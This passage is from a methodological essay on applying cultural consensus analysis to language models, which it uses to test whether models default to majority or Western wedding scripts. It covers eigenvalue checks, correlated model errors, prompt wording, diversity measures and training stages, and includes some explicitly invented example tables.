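| 29 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Across all 41 students, the competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real scores. In two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations were 0.978 and 0.89.

These tests don't settle whether agreement about customs indicates knowledge or only conformity, because wedding customs, unlike exam questions, have no correct answers independent of what people agree on. Romney and colleagues cite better evidence from the anthropologist J. S. Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster asked again, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

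Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which can distort the estimates. Two informants who know nothing and mark every statement "true" will match on all 40, giving a corrected match of 1. Making half the statements false doesn't prevent this, but it makes such people easy to spot. Romney and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis with covariance, a measure of agreement that such habits don't affect. Researchers can also ask open questions, like "What does the groom tie around the bride's neck?", where two people are unlikely to make the same guess. In Romney and colleagues' test with the general knowledge questions, one open question was as reliable as about five true-false ones.

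### Checking the fit and recovering the answers

Researchers can put the corrected matches in a table with a row and a column for each informant. If a single answer key explains all the agreement, each entry is the product of the two informants' competences, so one number per informant can reproduce the table, apart from chance variation. The table's eigenvalues measure how much of it each successive set of such numbers accounts for. For the 41 students, the largest eigenvalue was 13.95, followed by 2.71 and 2.28, and none of the estimated competences was negative. Researchers usually take a ratio of at least 3 to 1 between the first two eigenvalues as a sign of one shared answer key.

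Once the researcher has the competences, each informant's vote on a true-false question gets a weight of

ln[(1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)]

An informant with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of 2.20, and one with 0.2 has a weight of 0.41, so one informant at 0.8 can outvote five at 0.2. With the votes of all 41 students, the method recovered every answer but one. The exception was the false statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students believed.

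"True" would have been the right result if the question had been about what the students believed, and the same goes for questions about a local schema. But the method can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared mistake, which becomes a serious problem when the informants are language models trained on much the same text.

The weighted votes of just the four students in the table recovered 37 of the 40 answers, although two of the students knew very little. A simple majority vote would have tied on ten questions. The weights settled seven of those correctly, and the only mistakes were on the other three.

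### How many informants

Romney and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of informants needed to settle a given share of true-false questions at a chosen level of confidence. These are some of their figures:

| Average competence | 95% of questions, 0.95 confidence | 95% of questions, 0.99 confidence | 99% of questions, 0.999 confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | well over 30 |
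| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

A few informants are enough because independent agreement is strong evidence. Someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 85% of true-false questions right. Each vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a three-vote lead makes the odds about 180 to 1. With nine such informants, the correct answer leads by at least three votes on about 97% of questions.

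Stopping at nine people would be a mistake, though. The calculation assumes that the informants share one key, so it doesn't show how many people are needed to test whether they do. If a tenth of the community holds a different kind of wedding, a random sample of nine will miss that group 39% of the time. Nine is also far too few to estimate how often members mention an element when they describe a wedding. A more sensible minimum is probably about 30 informants, with at least ten from any group the researcher suspects may differ.

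### When the answers don't fit one key

Susan Weller's research on illness in Guatemala includes one set of answers that fits the assumption of a single shared schema well and another that fits it badly. The good fit comes from 24 people whom she asked which of 27 illnesses were contagious. When Romney and colleagues analysed their answers, the first factor (the one with the largest eigenvalue) accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82. All 24 people agreed that measles, smallpox and whooping cough were contagious and that arthritis, diabetes and four other conditions were not.

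Weller also asked 23 people which illnesses needed hot or cold medicines, a distinction many writers had treated as a belief shared across Latin America. This time the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative values on the first. Two groups with opposite views could produce this result, so Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 12 informants whose values were positive. The factors were still almost equal, at 24% and 22%, and negative values appeared again. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about which illnesses need hot or cold medicines.

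If informants' answers about part of a wedding don't show a shared schema, the researcher should first check the questions, since informants may have understood "typical" differently. If the questions are sound, there is no local schema for that part, so the researcher can't count intrusions or omissions in it. The spread of answers is still worth reporting. A model that gives one confident answer where members disagree has a fault, but it isn't replacing a local schema with a dominant one, because members don't share an answer.

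Informants may disagree about only part of the wedding. Tamil Brahmins might agree on nearly all the steps but disagree about why the groom sets out for Benares, so questions about the sequence of events and questions about their meaning need separate analyses.

Subgroups with different schemas should not be merged into one key. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, interviewed 149 people about bleeding after childbirth. Lay women and traditional birth attendants broadly shared one set of beliefs, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.9 and an average competence of 0.59. Skilled birth attendants differed from them over how much bleeding is normal, whether malevolent spirits play a part and what care to give. A single key would have hidden these differences, which a health programme needed to know about.

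The 3-to-1 rule is a poor guard against this mistake. Imagine that 10 Iyers and 10 Iyengars each have a competence of 0.8 in their own group's wedding, and that the two groups' keys differ on 10 of 40 true-false statements. The corrected match is 0.64 between members of the same group and 0.32 between members of different groups. Ignoring chance, the first two eigenvalues are

10 × (0.64 + 0.32) = 9.6 and 10 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 3.2

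which is a ratio of exactly 3. In general, for two groups of equal size and competence that disagree on a share *f* of the statements, the ratio is (1 − *f*)/*f*. Two groups that disagree on a fifth of everything would have a ratio of 4 and pass as one culture.

A smaller group is even easier to miss. If the sample has 16 Iyers and 4 Iyengars, and the two groups disagree on the same 10 statements, the ratio rises to about 6. The Iyers' estimated competence stays near 0.8. The Iyengars' falls to a little under 0.5, although they know their own weddings just as well, because the analysis in effect scores them against the Iyers' answers.

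The rule can also be too strict. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) applied a consensus model to eight data sets, including questions about state capitals and the malignancy of skin lesions. Four of the sets had ratios between 2.6 and 2.9. The model still performed well on data that missed the standard, so the ratio is best treated as a rough first check.

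A more direct test compares agreement within and between the groups the researcher recorded at the start: Iyers and Iyengars, Chennai and New Jersey, people under 40 and over 60. If people agree noticeably more within groups than between them, each group needs its own analysis. The second factor can help find divisions nobody anticipated, because members of one subgroup will tend to have positive values on it and members of the other negative values.

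Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, also consider how much each person draws on each schema. A bride in Chennai may know both the kind of wedding her grandmother had and the kind seen on film, and answer from either depending on how she reads the question. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe a simpler kind of model that allows several answer keys but assigns each respondent to only one. It also estimates how difficult each question is and how each person tends to use the response scale.

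Gürkan and Suchow extend this model to predict a group's answers to questions nobody asked, using representations from neural networks trained on large collections of text or images. This is useful when data are scarce, but a study of cultural defaults should avoid it. If the representations favour the dominant schema, the predictions could introduce that schema into the human baseline, and the language model's answers would then seem to match those of local people.

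When there really are two schemas, the researcher should keep both keys. If a prompt names the Iyengars, the researcher should score the description against the Iyengar key. If the prompt says only "Tamil Brahmin", a description that fits either key should count as local.

### Language models as informants

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used consensus analysis to compare ten language models with World Values Survey respondents. They chose five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with high ethnic diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). The 146 questions covered 12 domains, from corruption to religious values. For each country, each model answered as someone from that country under six prompt wordings, which produced 60 rows of model answers per country.

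They inferred one set of consensus answers from the people in each country and another from the 60 rows. Their first measure, consensus consistency, is the share of questions on which the two sets match after rounding to the nearest option on the response scale. Their second, the difference in variance, is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among people. A positive value means the models agree with one another more closely than people do.

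Pothugunta and Lalor found three patterns. In consensus inflation, the models give the same answers as people but agree on them too strongly. In a consensus gap, people share an answer but the models don't form a coherent one. In a heterogeneity gap, the models agree closely with one another on answers that often differ from people's.

| Domain | Consistency, high / low diversity | Difference in variance, high / low diversity | Pattern |
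| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.228 / 0.121 | Consensus inflation |
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.167 / 0.176 | Consensus inflation |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.031 / −0.305 | Consensus gap, in the low-diversity countries |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.202 / 0.150 | Heterogeneity gap |
| Economic values | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.139 / 0.082 | Heterogeneity gap |

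The heterogeneity gap is the most interesting result for the study of defaults, because a dominant schema shared by all the models would produce it. The study can't show which culture any such schema comes from, since it compares the models' answers for each country only with those of people from that country. The evidence for a majority-culture default would be much stronger if the models' answers for Peru differed from the Peruvian consensus but matched the American one.

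The consensus gap is weak evidence about culture. The sample questions for happiness and well-being ask how often in the past year respondents or their families went without enough food, medicine, cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. A family in Athens that went hungry and a neighbouring family that didn't should give different answers, and both would be correct. Strong agreement among the Dutch mostly reflects how few Dutch people go hungry. Because these questions have no shared set of correct answers, they don't meet the first assumption of consensus analysis.

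Ethical values might be a better example of a consensus gap. The difference in variance for this domain was −0.101 in the high-diversity countries and −0.216 in the low-diversity ones, and consistency was below 0.5 in both. But the smallest models tended to fit worst here, so part of the gap may reflect their limited ability.

The response scales also affect the consistency scores. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. If the people's average on a science question is 6.4 and the models' is 6.6, they round to 6 and 7 and count as a disagreement. The same difference matters more on a four-point scale, but two consensus answers are also much more likely to land on the same option. This could explain some of the contrast between inflation on corruption and a heterogeneity gap on science. Reporting the average distance between answers as a fraction of the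 scale would remove the problem.

Consensus inflation may also have a simpler explanation. Survey respondents gave their own views, while most of the prompts were about how "someone from" a country would answer, which calls for the typical answer. Sixty Japanese people would probably agree more about what Japanese people think of corruption than about corruption itself. Pothugunta and Lalor also set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. To test whether models exaggerate a consensus, a researcher would need to ask people how their compatriots would answer.

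### Sixty rows are not sixty informants

The models' answers aren't independent, which is the strongest reason for caution. Five of the ten models are versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two more are versions of Meta's Llama, two come from OpenAI, and the last is Microsoft's Phi-3. Each model appears six times, with identical weights and slightly different instructions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated answers add. They had 15 models estimate quantities such as those in physics competitions, and calculated how many independent answers a group of *N* is worth when the correlation between errors is *ρ*:

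*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers carried as much information as 1.10 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65. If the same correlations held for the 60 rows in each country, those rows would be equivalent to about 1.6 informants. Questions about values may well produce different correlations, but the correlations would have to be far lower for 60 to fairly describe the sample size.

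Studies of other subjects also find that language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Consensus analysis was designed for informants like the human forecasters, whose errors are only weakly correlated.

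Consensus analysis can also place shared errors in the answer key with high confidence. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. A consensus analysis of those models would treat those 172 answers as culturally correct.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that models can pass the 3-to-1 test without representing a culture. For each of 20 countries, Dao-Sy and colleagues had the same model answer as four personas written from World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older group, and a national average. The personas judged 310 dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash. Dao-Sy and colleagues used the test to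 check that the personas hadn't split into unrelated caricatures. The personas passed in all 20 countries with two different models, with median ratios of 23.3 and 22.2.

When Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the preferences their method produced for each country with those of real people, the results fit the right country no better than a randomly assigned one. The four personas agreed with each other, but that could easily be because they shared the same model weights. Their ratio of 23 is therefore very weak evidence of a shared culture, though it would be extraordinary evidence if it came from four strangers.

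Pothugunta and Lalor repeated their analysis separately for each prompt and each model, and found that the domain remained the main influence on the results. This is a useful check that no single wording or model produced the patterns. It can't detect errors that all the models share, because those would appear in every version of the analysis.

The researcher should infer the answer key from people alone and then score each model against it. Pothugunta and Lalor do this when they compare separate consensus answers, but they analyse people and models together to estimate the models' competence. Adding 60 rows of model answers hardly matters in a national survey. In a study of weddings with 20 Tamil Brahmin informants, 60 rows of closely matching model answers would determine the key, and the informants would receive low competence scores for disagreeing with the models.

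### Competence and the majority

In the joint analysis, people had the highest average competence in domains such as migration and social trust, but models scored higher in some others. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a higher score for models reflects closer agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge. For example, suppose each person has a 70% chance of giving the shared answer to a true-false question, which corresponds to a competence of 0.4. Two people match on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions, while a model that always gives the most common answer matches each person on 70%. Consensus analysis would estimate the model's competence at 1, the maximum, even though no member of the community answers as it does.

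Scoring models by their agreement with the majority can also count the most accurate model's correct answers as errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A model can get a high competence score by defaulting to a country's majority culture, which is the problem the study is looking for. On religious values, for example, the models' consensus matched people's on every question in all five of the high-diversity countries. One of these is Malaysia, where two randomly chosen people have a 59% chance of belonging to different ethnic groups. The Muslim majority has the most influence on the national consensus there, so a model that gave every Malaysian the majority's answers would get the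 same perfect score. That score is therefore almost no evidence of how well the models represent Malaysia's Tamil Hindus. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of values across Europe, likewise notes that a majority profile for a country or culture disregards minority perspectives.

National surveys usually contain too few members of a small community to solve this. A group that makes up 2% of the population will supply about 20 of 1,000 respondents, and perhaps none from the town or sect under study. To test a minority's schema, researchers therefore have to recruit its members deliberately and infer a key from their answers alone.

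The questions on which the minority and majority keys differ should then be scored separately. Suppose that Iyers and Iyengars differ on 10 of 40 statements, and that a model answering about an Iyengar wedding gives the Iyer answer to 8 of the 10. If it gets the other 30 right, it agrees with the Iyengar key on 32 of 40 statements. Its overall score is a respectable 80%, but its score on the statements where the two communities differ is only 20%.

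## Asking the model without naming a culture

Once people have supplied an answer key, it helps to ask the model about "a wedding" before asking about an Iyer wedding in Chennai. The first prompt is unconditioned, meaning that it names no culture, place or user identity. The answers show which script the model uses by default, and that script is a likely source of intrusions when a later prompt names a community. Without this step, the researcher has to guess which foreign elements to look for. Asking about "an Indian wedding" without naming a community will find a national default in the same way.

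### Writing the prompt

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a good pattern for an unconditioned prompt: "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner." The prompt doesn't mention culture, but the model has to include some food to finish the scene. "Write 150 words about a wedding" would work the same way.

Small cues can spoil such a prompt by hinting at a culture. Zhao and colleagues used such a cue deliberately in another version, where they replaced "a person" with a name common in one country, such as Juan. The couple in the wedding prompt should therefore have no names. "Describe a wedding from the walk down the aisle to the reception" doesn't name a country either, but its details already imply a white wedding.

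Small changes in wording can change a model's answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models for one-word examples of everyday categories. When the prompt was "Name a gemstone", the answers were diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). When it asked for "a precious stone", 88% were diamond. Asking for something unusual doesn't produce much variety either. For "an unusual fruit", 44 models answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. "A wedding", "a typical wedding" and "a traditional wedding" may likewise produce different scripts, so a study needs to use several wordings and report the results for each.

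The researcher should also control the rest of the model's input. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, can reveal a location, and so can a chat app's memory of earlier conversations. Each request should start a new conversation, because the model may avoid repeating a wedding description it has already given in the same one.

### How many answers to collect

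A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one description shows little about its default. The table gives the plausible range for a script's true share when it appears in half the answers. It also gives the chance of missing a script that the model produces 5% of the time.

| Answers | Plausible range if half show a script | Chance of missing a 5% script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 15% to 85% | 66% |
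| 50 | 36% to 64% | 8% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | almost none |

Parikh collected eight answers per model for each category, which is enough to describe a large group of models but too few to show much about one model's habits in one category. Zhao and colleagues collected 500 per prompt. For questions about weddings, a reasonable minimum is 100 answers from each model, with 20 for each of five wordings. More answers to a single wording would only measure the effect of that wording more precisely.

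The temperature should stay at the level ordinary users get. At zero, a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so the test misses the other answers users would see. Some services also ignore the setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of 105 models returned answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Turning reasoning on made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off.

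### Summarising the answers

Suppose a scorer sorts 100 wedding descriptions from each of two models by script. These figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White wedding | 85 | 50 |
| Filmed north Indian wedding | 5 | 50 |
| Japanese Shinto wedding | 5 | 0 |
| Yoruba wedding | 5 | 0 |
| Share of the commonest answer | 85% | 50% |
| Number of distinct answers | 4 | 2 |
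| Entropy | 0.85 bits | 1 bit |
| Normalised entropy | 0.42 | 1 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

For model A, the white wedding contributes −0.85 × log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.20, and each of the other three scripts contributes −0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.22. The entropy is their sum, about 0.85 bits. With four scripts, entropy ranges from 0 bits if the model always gives the same one to log₂ 4 = 2 bits if all four are equally common. Dividing by 2 gives model A a normalised entropy of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

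No single measure is enough. Model A gives more distinct answers, but most of them follow one script. Model B has perfect normalised entropy but produces only two scripts. The number of distinct answers also grows with the sample, so it is comparable only between samples of equal size. All of these figures measure how concentrated the answers are, not whose culture they follow, so they would be the same if model A had described 85 Punjabi weddings.

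Surprisal compares an answer with a reference group's answers. An answer with probability *p* in the reference group has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, so each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Parikh uses all the other models as the reference group and adds one to every count, so that a new answer doesn't get an infinite score:

surprisal = −log₂[(*c* + 1)/(*N* + *V*)]

Here *c* is how often the other models gave the answer, *N* is the total number of their answers and *V* is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there are ten different answers in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842) ≈ 0.09 bits, while an answer no other model gave scores −log₂(1/842) ≈ 9.7 bits.

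This version measures how closely a model's answers conform to those of other models. For a study of cultural defaults, it would be more useful to compare the model's answers with people's answers, one community at a time. The community whose descriptions make the model's answers least surprising is the best candidate for the source of its default.

### Asking the model to choose a place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested which countries models pick as examples. Its dataset, CROQ, contains 1,320 open questions on 66 subtopics, translated into 24 languages. Each question tells the model to choose the place, as in "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Eight models answered, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since superseded.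 GPT-4o-mini then identified the places in each answer, with 98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 items.

Countries where the prompt's language is official accounted for 43% to 78% of the references, depending on the model. Command-R's 43% is low partly because the judge found no place in 4,815 of its 31,680 answers. Leaving those answers out raises its share to about 51%.

Among countries other than the prompt language's own, Japan came first with 13,261 references and the United States second with 9,518. The counting method exaggerates this gap. English prompts added 2,893 references to Japan's total but none to the American one, since the United States counts as an "own" country in English. Japanese prompts had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In the 22 remaining languages, Japan received more references than the United States in 11 and fewer in 11. Yet even in English, the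 models named Japan more often than the United States, which they named 2,028 times.

Telling the model to choose a place makes culture the topic. The model may then name a country because people write about its customs as distinctive, even if it doesn't default to those customs when the prompt leaves culture out. For example, a model might answer a CROQ-style question about weddings with "In Japan, couples exchange cups of sake", but still put the bride in a white gown when asked only to describe a wedding.

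There is evidence that the countries a model names can differ from those whose schemas it uses. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that, without cultural cues, models' answers fitted the documented behaviour of five English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points better than that of other countries. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) had models choose between everyday customs from 12 cultures, and about 35% of the models' choices were British or American. CROQ is therefore good evidence of which countries models name, but weak evidence of which schema they would use to fill in the details of a wedding.

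### More uniform than people

Parikh's census measures how narrow the defaults are by giving 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, including recent ones like GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Even when told to "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

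The one-word limit doesn't explain most of this. Without it, 95% of the models' replies still named oak first. Names of people are an exception, since the painter the models usually chose changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the limit was lifted.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first item on each person's free list. Only 31% of people began with oak. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's.

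The pooled data include eight answers from each of 105 models but only one from each person. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the gap.

The people were American undergraduates in about 2004. Their lists are useful for measuring how much people vary, although a broader population would probably vary more. They can't show whether models' answers are closer to American categories than to Indian or Nigerian ones, because the comparison includes only one country. The models' top answer matched the students' in only five of the 14 categories.

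The category "country" shows how misleading a direct comparison between students and models can be. The United States was the first answer of 66% of the students, who were naming their own country. The models named it twice in 820 answers and favoured others, such as Japan, France and Canada. This gap is poor evidence that the students' cultural defaults are far more American than the models', because a model has no home country to name. How rarely it names the United States also tells us little about what food it would describe at a wedding.

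Parikh's results also give some reason to doubt that a default is simply whatever the training text mentions most. The models' most common answer was also the answer with the highest general word frequency in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had sampled answers in proportion to word frequency, that answer would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the 63% observed. However, general word frequency is only a rough proxy, because a count of the word "oak" doesn't measure how often people offer oak as an example of a tree, which is what matters for "Name a tree".

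### Counting what the answers mention

In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for culturally specific items in longer answers, to get closer to an ordinary request. They built SCALE, a repository of dishes, festivals, garments, landmarks and other items from 29 countries. They put 35 underspecified prompts, such as "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?", to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. A country's score is the fraction of answers that mention at least one of its items, averaged over seven topics.

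The United States scored highest for both models. Eleven of the 29 countries scored below 0.10 with Gemini, and five did with GPT-4o. But two of the seven topics are sports teams and sportspeople, and American leagues are especially famous. The last two columns below show the averages without those two topics.

| Country | Gemini | GPT-4o | Gemini, without sport | GPT-4o, without sport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
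| United States | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| China | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Japan | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Indonesia | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Excluding sport shrinks the American lead for Gemini and eliminates it for GPT-4o. Indonesia and Nigeria remain underrepresented, so that finding is more robust. Even so, these differences could partly reflect the repository, since a country with more recorded items has more chances of a match.

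Many of the prompts are also requests for a list, such as "What are the major festivals in the world?" A list that includes Diwali and Carnival shows that the model can mention them when asked for variety, but not which festival it would describe if asked for only one.

A repository of national items can also miss the most ordinary defaults. Gemini scored 0 for American clothing, although one prompt asked for the typical attire of the 1920s. An answer about flapper dresses would suggest a Western default, but would raise the American score only if SCALE listed the dress as American. A white wedding poses the same problem, because a cake, a ring and a bouquet don't obviously belong to any country, but scoring weddings by script avoids it.

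Zhao and colleagues' neutral prompts are closer to the wedding case because they call for a scene rather than a survey. The full study covers 13 languages, seven models and six topics, including food, clothing and music. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the items in each text and Wikidata, a public database, to find where each item came from.

With neutral prompts, Llama 3 tended to mention items from countries where the prompt's language is spoken, such as Turkish items in Turkish. Items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared across languages. An item's origin is an imperfect guide to the schema, though. This kind of analysis counts spaghetti as Italian, but an English text about someone eating it for dinner could easily be set in the United States.

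### The prompt's language is a cue

These results mean that a prompt is never completely free of culture, even when it names none, because it has to be in some language. In CROQ, the share of references to countries where the prompt's language is official ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Prompts in languages with less text on the web generally led to answers that named fewer countries. The correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the number of countries named was 0.84.

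English has the lowest share, which means only that models use English to talk about many places. English is still not a neutral choice, because a default measured in English applies to people who write in English, and someone who writes in Tamil may get a different one.

The researcher should ask the model to describe a wedding in English, Hindi and Tamil, and report the results for each language separately. If the English answers describe a bride in a white gown and the Tamil answers describe a bride receiving a thali, the default depends on the language. If the Tamil answers include a sangeet and a groom on a mare, that would suggest that the national schema has displaced the regional one. Averaging the results across languages would hide both patterns.

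Prompts also need careful translation. Tamil has more than one word for a wedding, including "kalyanam", which comes from Sanskrit, and the more formal "thirumanam". A model might describe a different ceremony depending on the word, so researchers should test both and have native speakers check the prompts. They should also check the language of the reply. In Zhao and colleagues' pilot, Mistral often answered in English whatever the prompt's language, and Qwen answered in Chinese up to 80% of the time, until the team told the models to reply in the prompt's language.

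The language of a prompt is also a coarse cue to culture. Tamil suggests Tamil Nadu, Sri Lanka or Singapore, but it does not single out Brahmins, let alone Iyers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that prompting in local languages improved accuracy only modestly.

### When the defaults appear in training

When developers release a model at several stages of training, researchers can see at which stage a default appears. The first stage is the base model, which has had only pretraining. Developers usually turn it into the finished model through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on rankings of answers, then reinforcement learning that rewards good answers.

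Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English CROQ questions to 12 open models before and after post-training. Normalised entropy fell in every model except Gemma-2-9B. They could also test four OLMo models right after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the change had happened by then. During that stage, OLMo-2-7B's references to the United States rose from 97 to 520, and OLMo-3-7B's references to Japan from 35 to 395. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data.

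Part of the fall in normalised entropy may come from how it is calculated. Ten of the 12 models named more countries after post-training, and normalising apparently divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number. Gemma-2-27B named 80 countries before post-training and 154 after, while its normalised entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Undoing the division gives an entropy of about 4.9 bits before and 5.3 after, so its answers became more spread out. The same calculation still shows a fall for nine of the 12 models, which supports the general finding.

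Base models also needed a different prompt, with worked examples in which the answer begins by choosing a country. As a check, the researchers gave this prompt to three finished OLMo models, and the preference for a few countries, including Japan and the United States, largely remained. The base models' answers are less certain, since OLMo-3-7B's base model gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions.

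Parikh found the largest increase at the same stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the other models' favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed. But base models often produce rambling text instead of an answer, so Parikh also compared the probabilities they gave to each category's most popular answers. The base models already ranked the favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning didn't raise that figure, but it made the model more likely to give an answer it already ranked first.

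An experiment with metaphors supports the same conclusion. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on examples that taught it the format of a metaphor but never mentioned the topics in the test. The model still had clear favourite images for four of the five topics. Adding one example could strengthen an image the model already favoured, but adding "Time is a sandwich" once had no effect. The model adopted that image only after five to seven repetitions. Base models also settled on stock images when the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

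The stage at which a model loses variety also depends on its training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, such as summarising, mathematics and story writing. The version fine-tuned on reasoning examples from two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The other, trained on a broader mix, lost 38% by the end of that stage and another 23% when it learned from rankings.

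These studies make it likely that supervised fine-tuning turns a preference already present in the base model into a regular default. Fine-tuning may also create some new defaults. OLMo-3-7B's base model named the United States five times as often as Japan, but after fine-tuning the model named Japan much more often than the United States. Strengthening an existing preference wouldn't reverse the order, although the base model's ranking is less reliable because many of its answers were missing.

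For weddings, a researcher could test an open model more directly by giving it a description that stops just before the groom arrives. At each stage of training, the researcher would compare the probabilities that the model continues with the groom on a horse, at the altar, or on the road to Benares with an umbrella.

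## Naming the culture and measuring what changes

Once a researcher knows what a model describes by default, the next step is to name a culture and measure how much the descriptions change. In a graded design, the researcher asks for "a wedding", "an Indian wedding" and "a Tamil Brahmin wedding", keeping the rest of the request the same. The table compares invented results for 100 model descriptions at each level with those for 100 descriptions written by Tamil Brahmins.

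| Descriptions that mention | "a wedding" | "an Indian wedding" | "a Tamil Brahmin wedding" | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A white gown | 85 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A sangeet | 3 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| The Kashi Yatra | 0 | 5 | 45 | 75 |

Comparing "a wedding" with "an Indian wedding" shows whether naming a country displaces the global default. In this example it does, since the white gown nearly disappears, but a national default replaces it, with a sangeet in 90 descriptions. Adding the community's name shows how much the national default weakens. The members' column shows the gap that remains, since the model still mentions a sangeet twice as often as members do.

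Steerability is how far a model's answers move towards a culture when the prompt names it. For a single element, one way to calculate it is

steerability = (share after naming − share before) / (members' share − share before)

For the sangeet, the ratio is (60 − 90)/(30 − 90) = 0.5, so naming the community moves the model halfway from its Indian default to the members' figure. For the Kashi Yatra, it is (45 − 5)/(75 − 5) ≈ 0.57. A model that included the Kashi Yatra in all 100 descriptions would score 1.36. A ratio well above 1 means the model has overshot the members' figure, which may be a sign of stereotyping. The ratio is useless for elements that members mention about as often as the model does by default, because the denominator is then close to zero.

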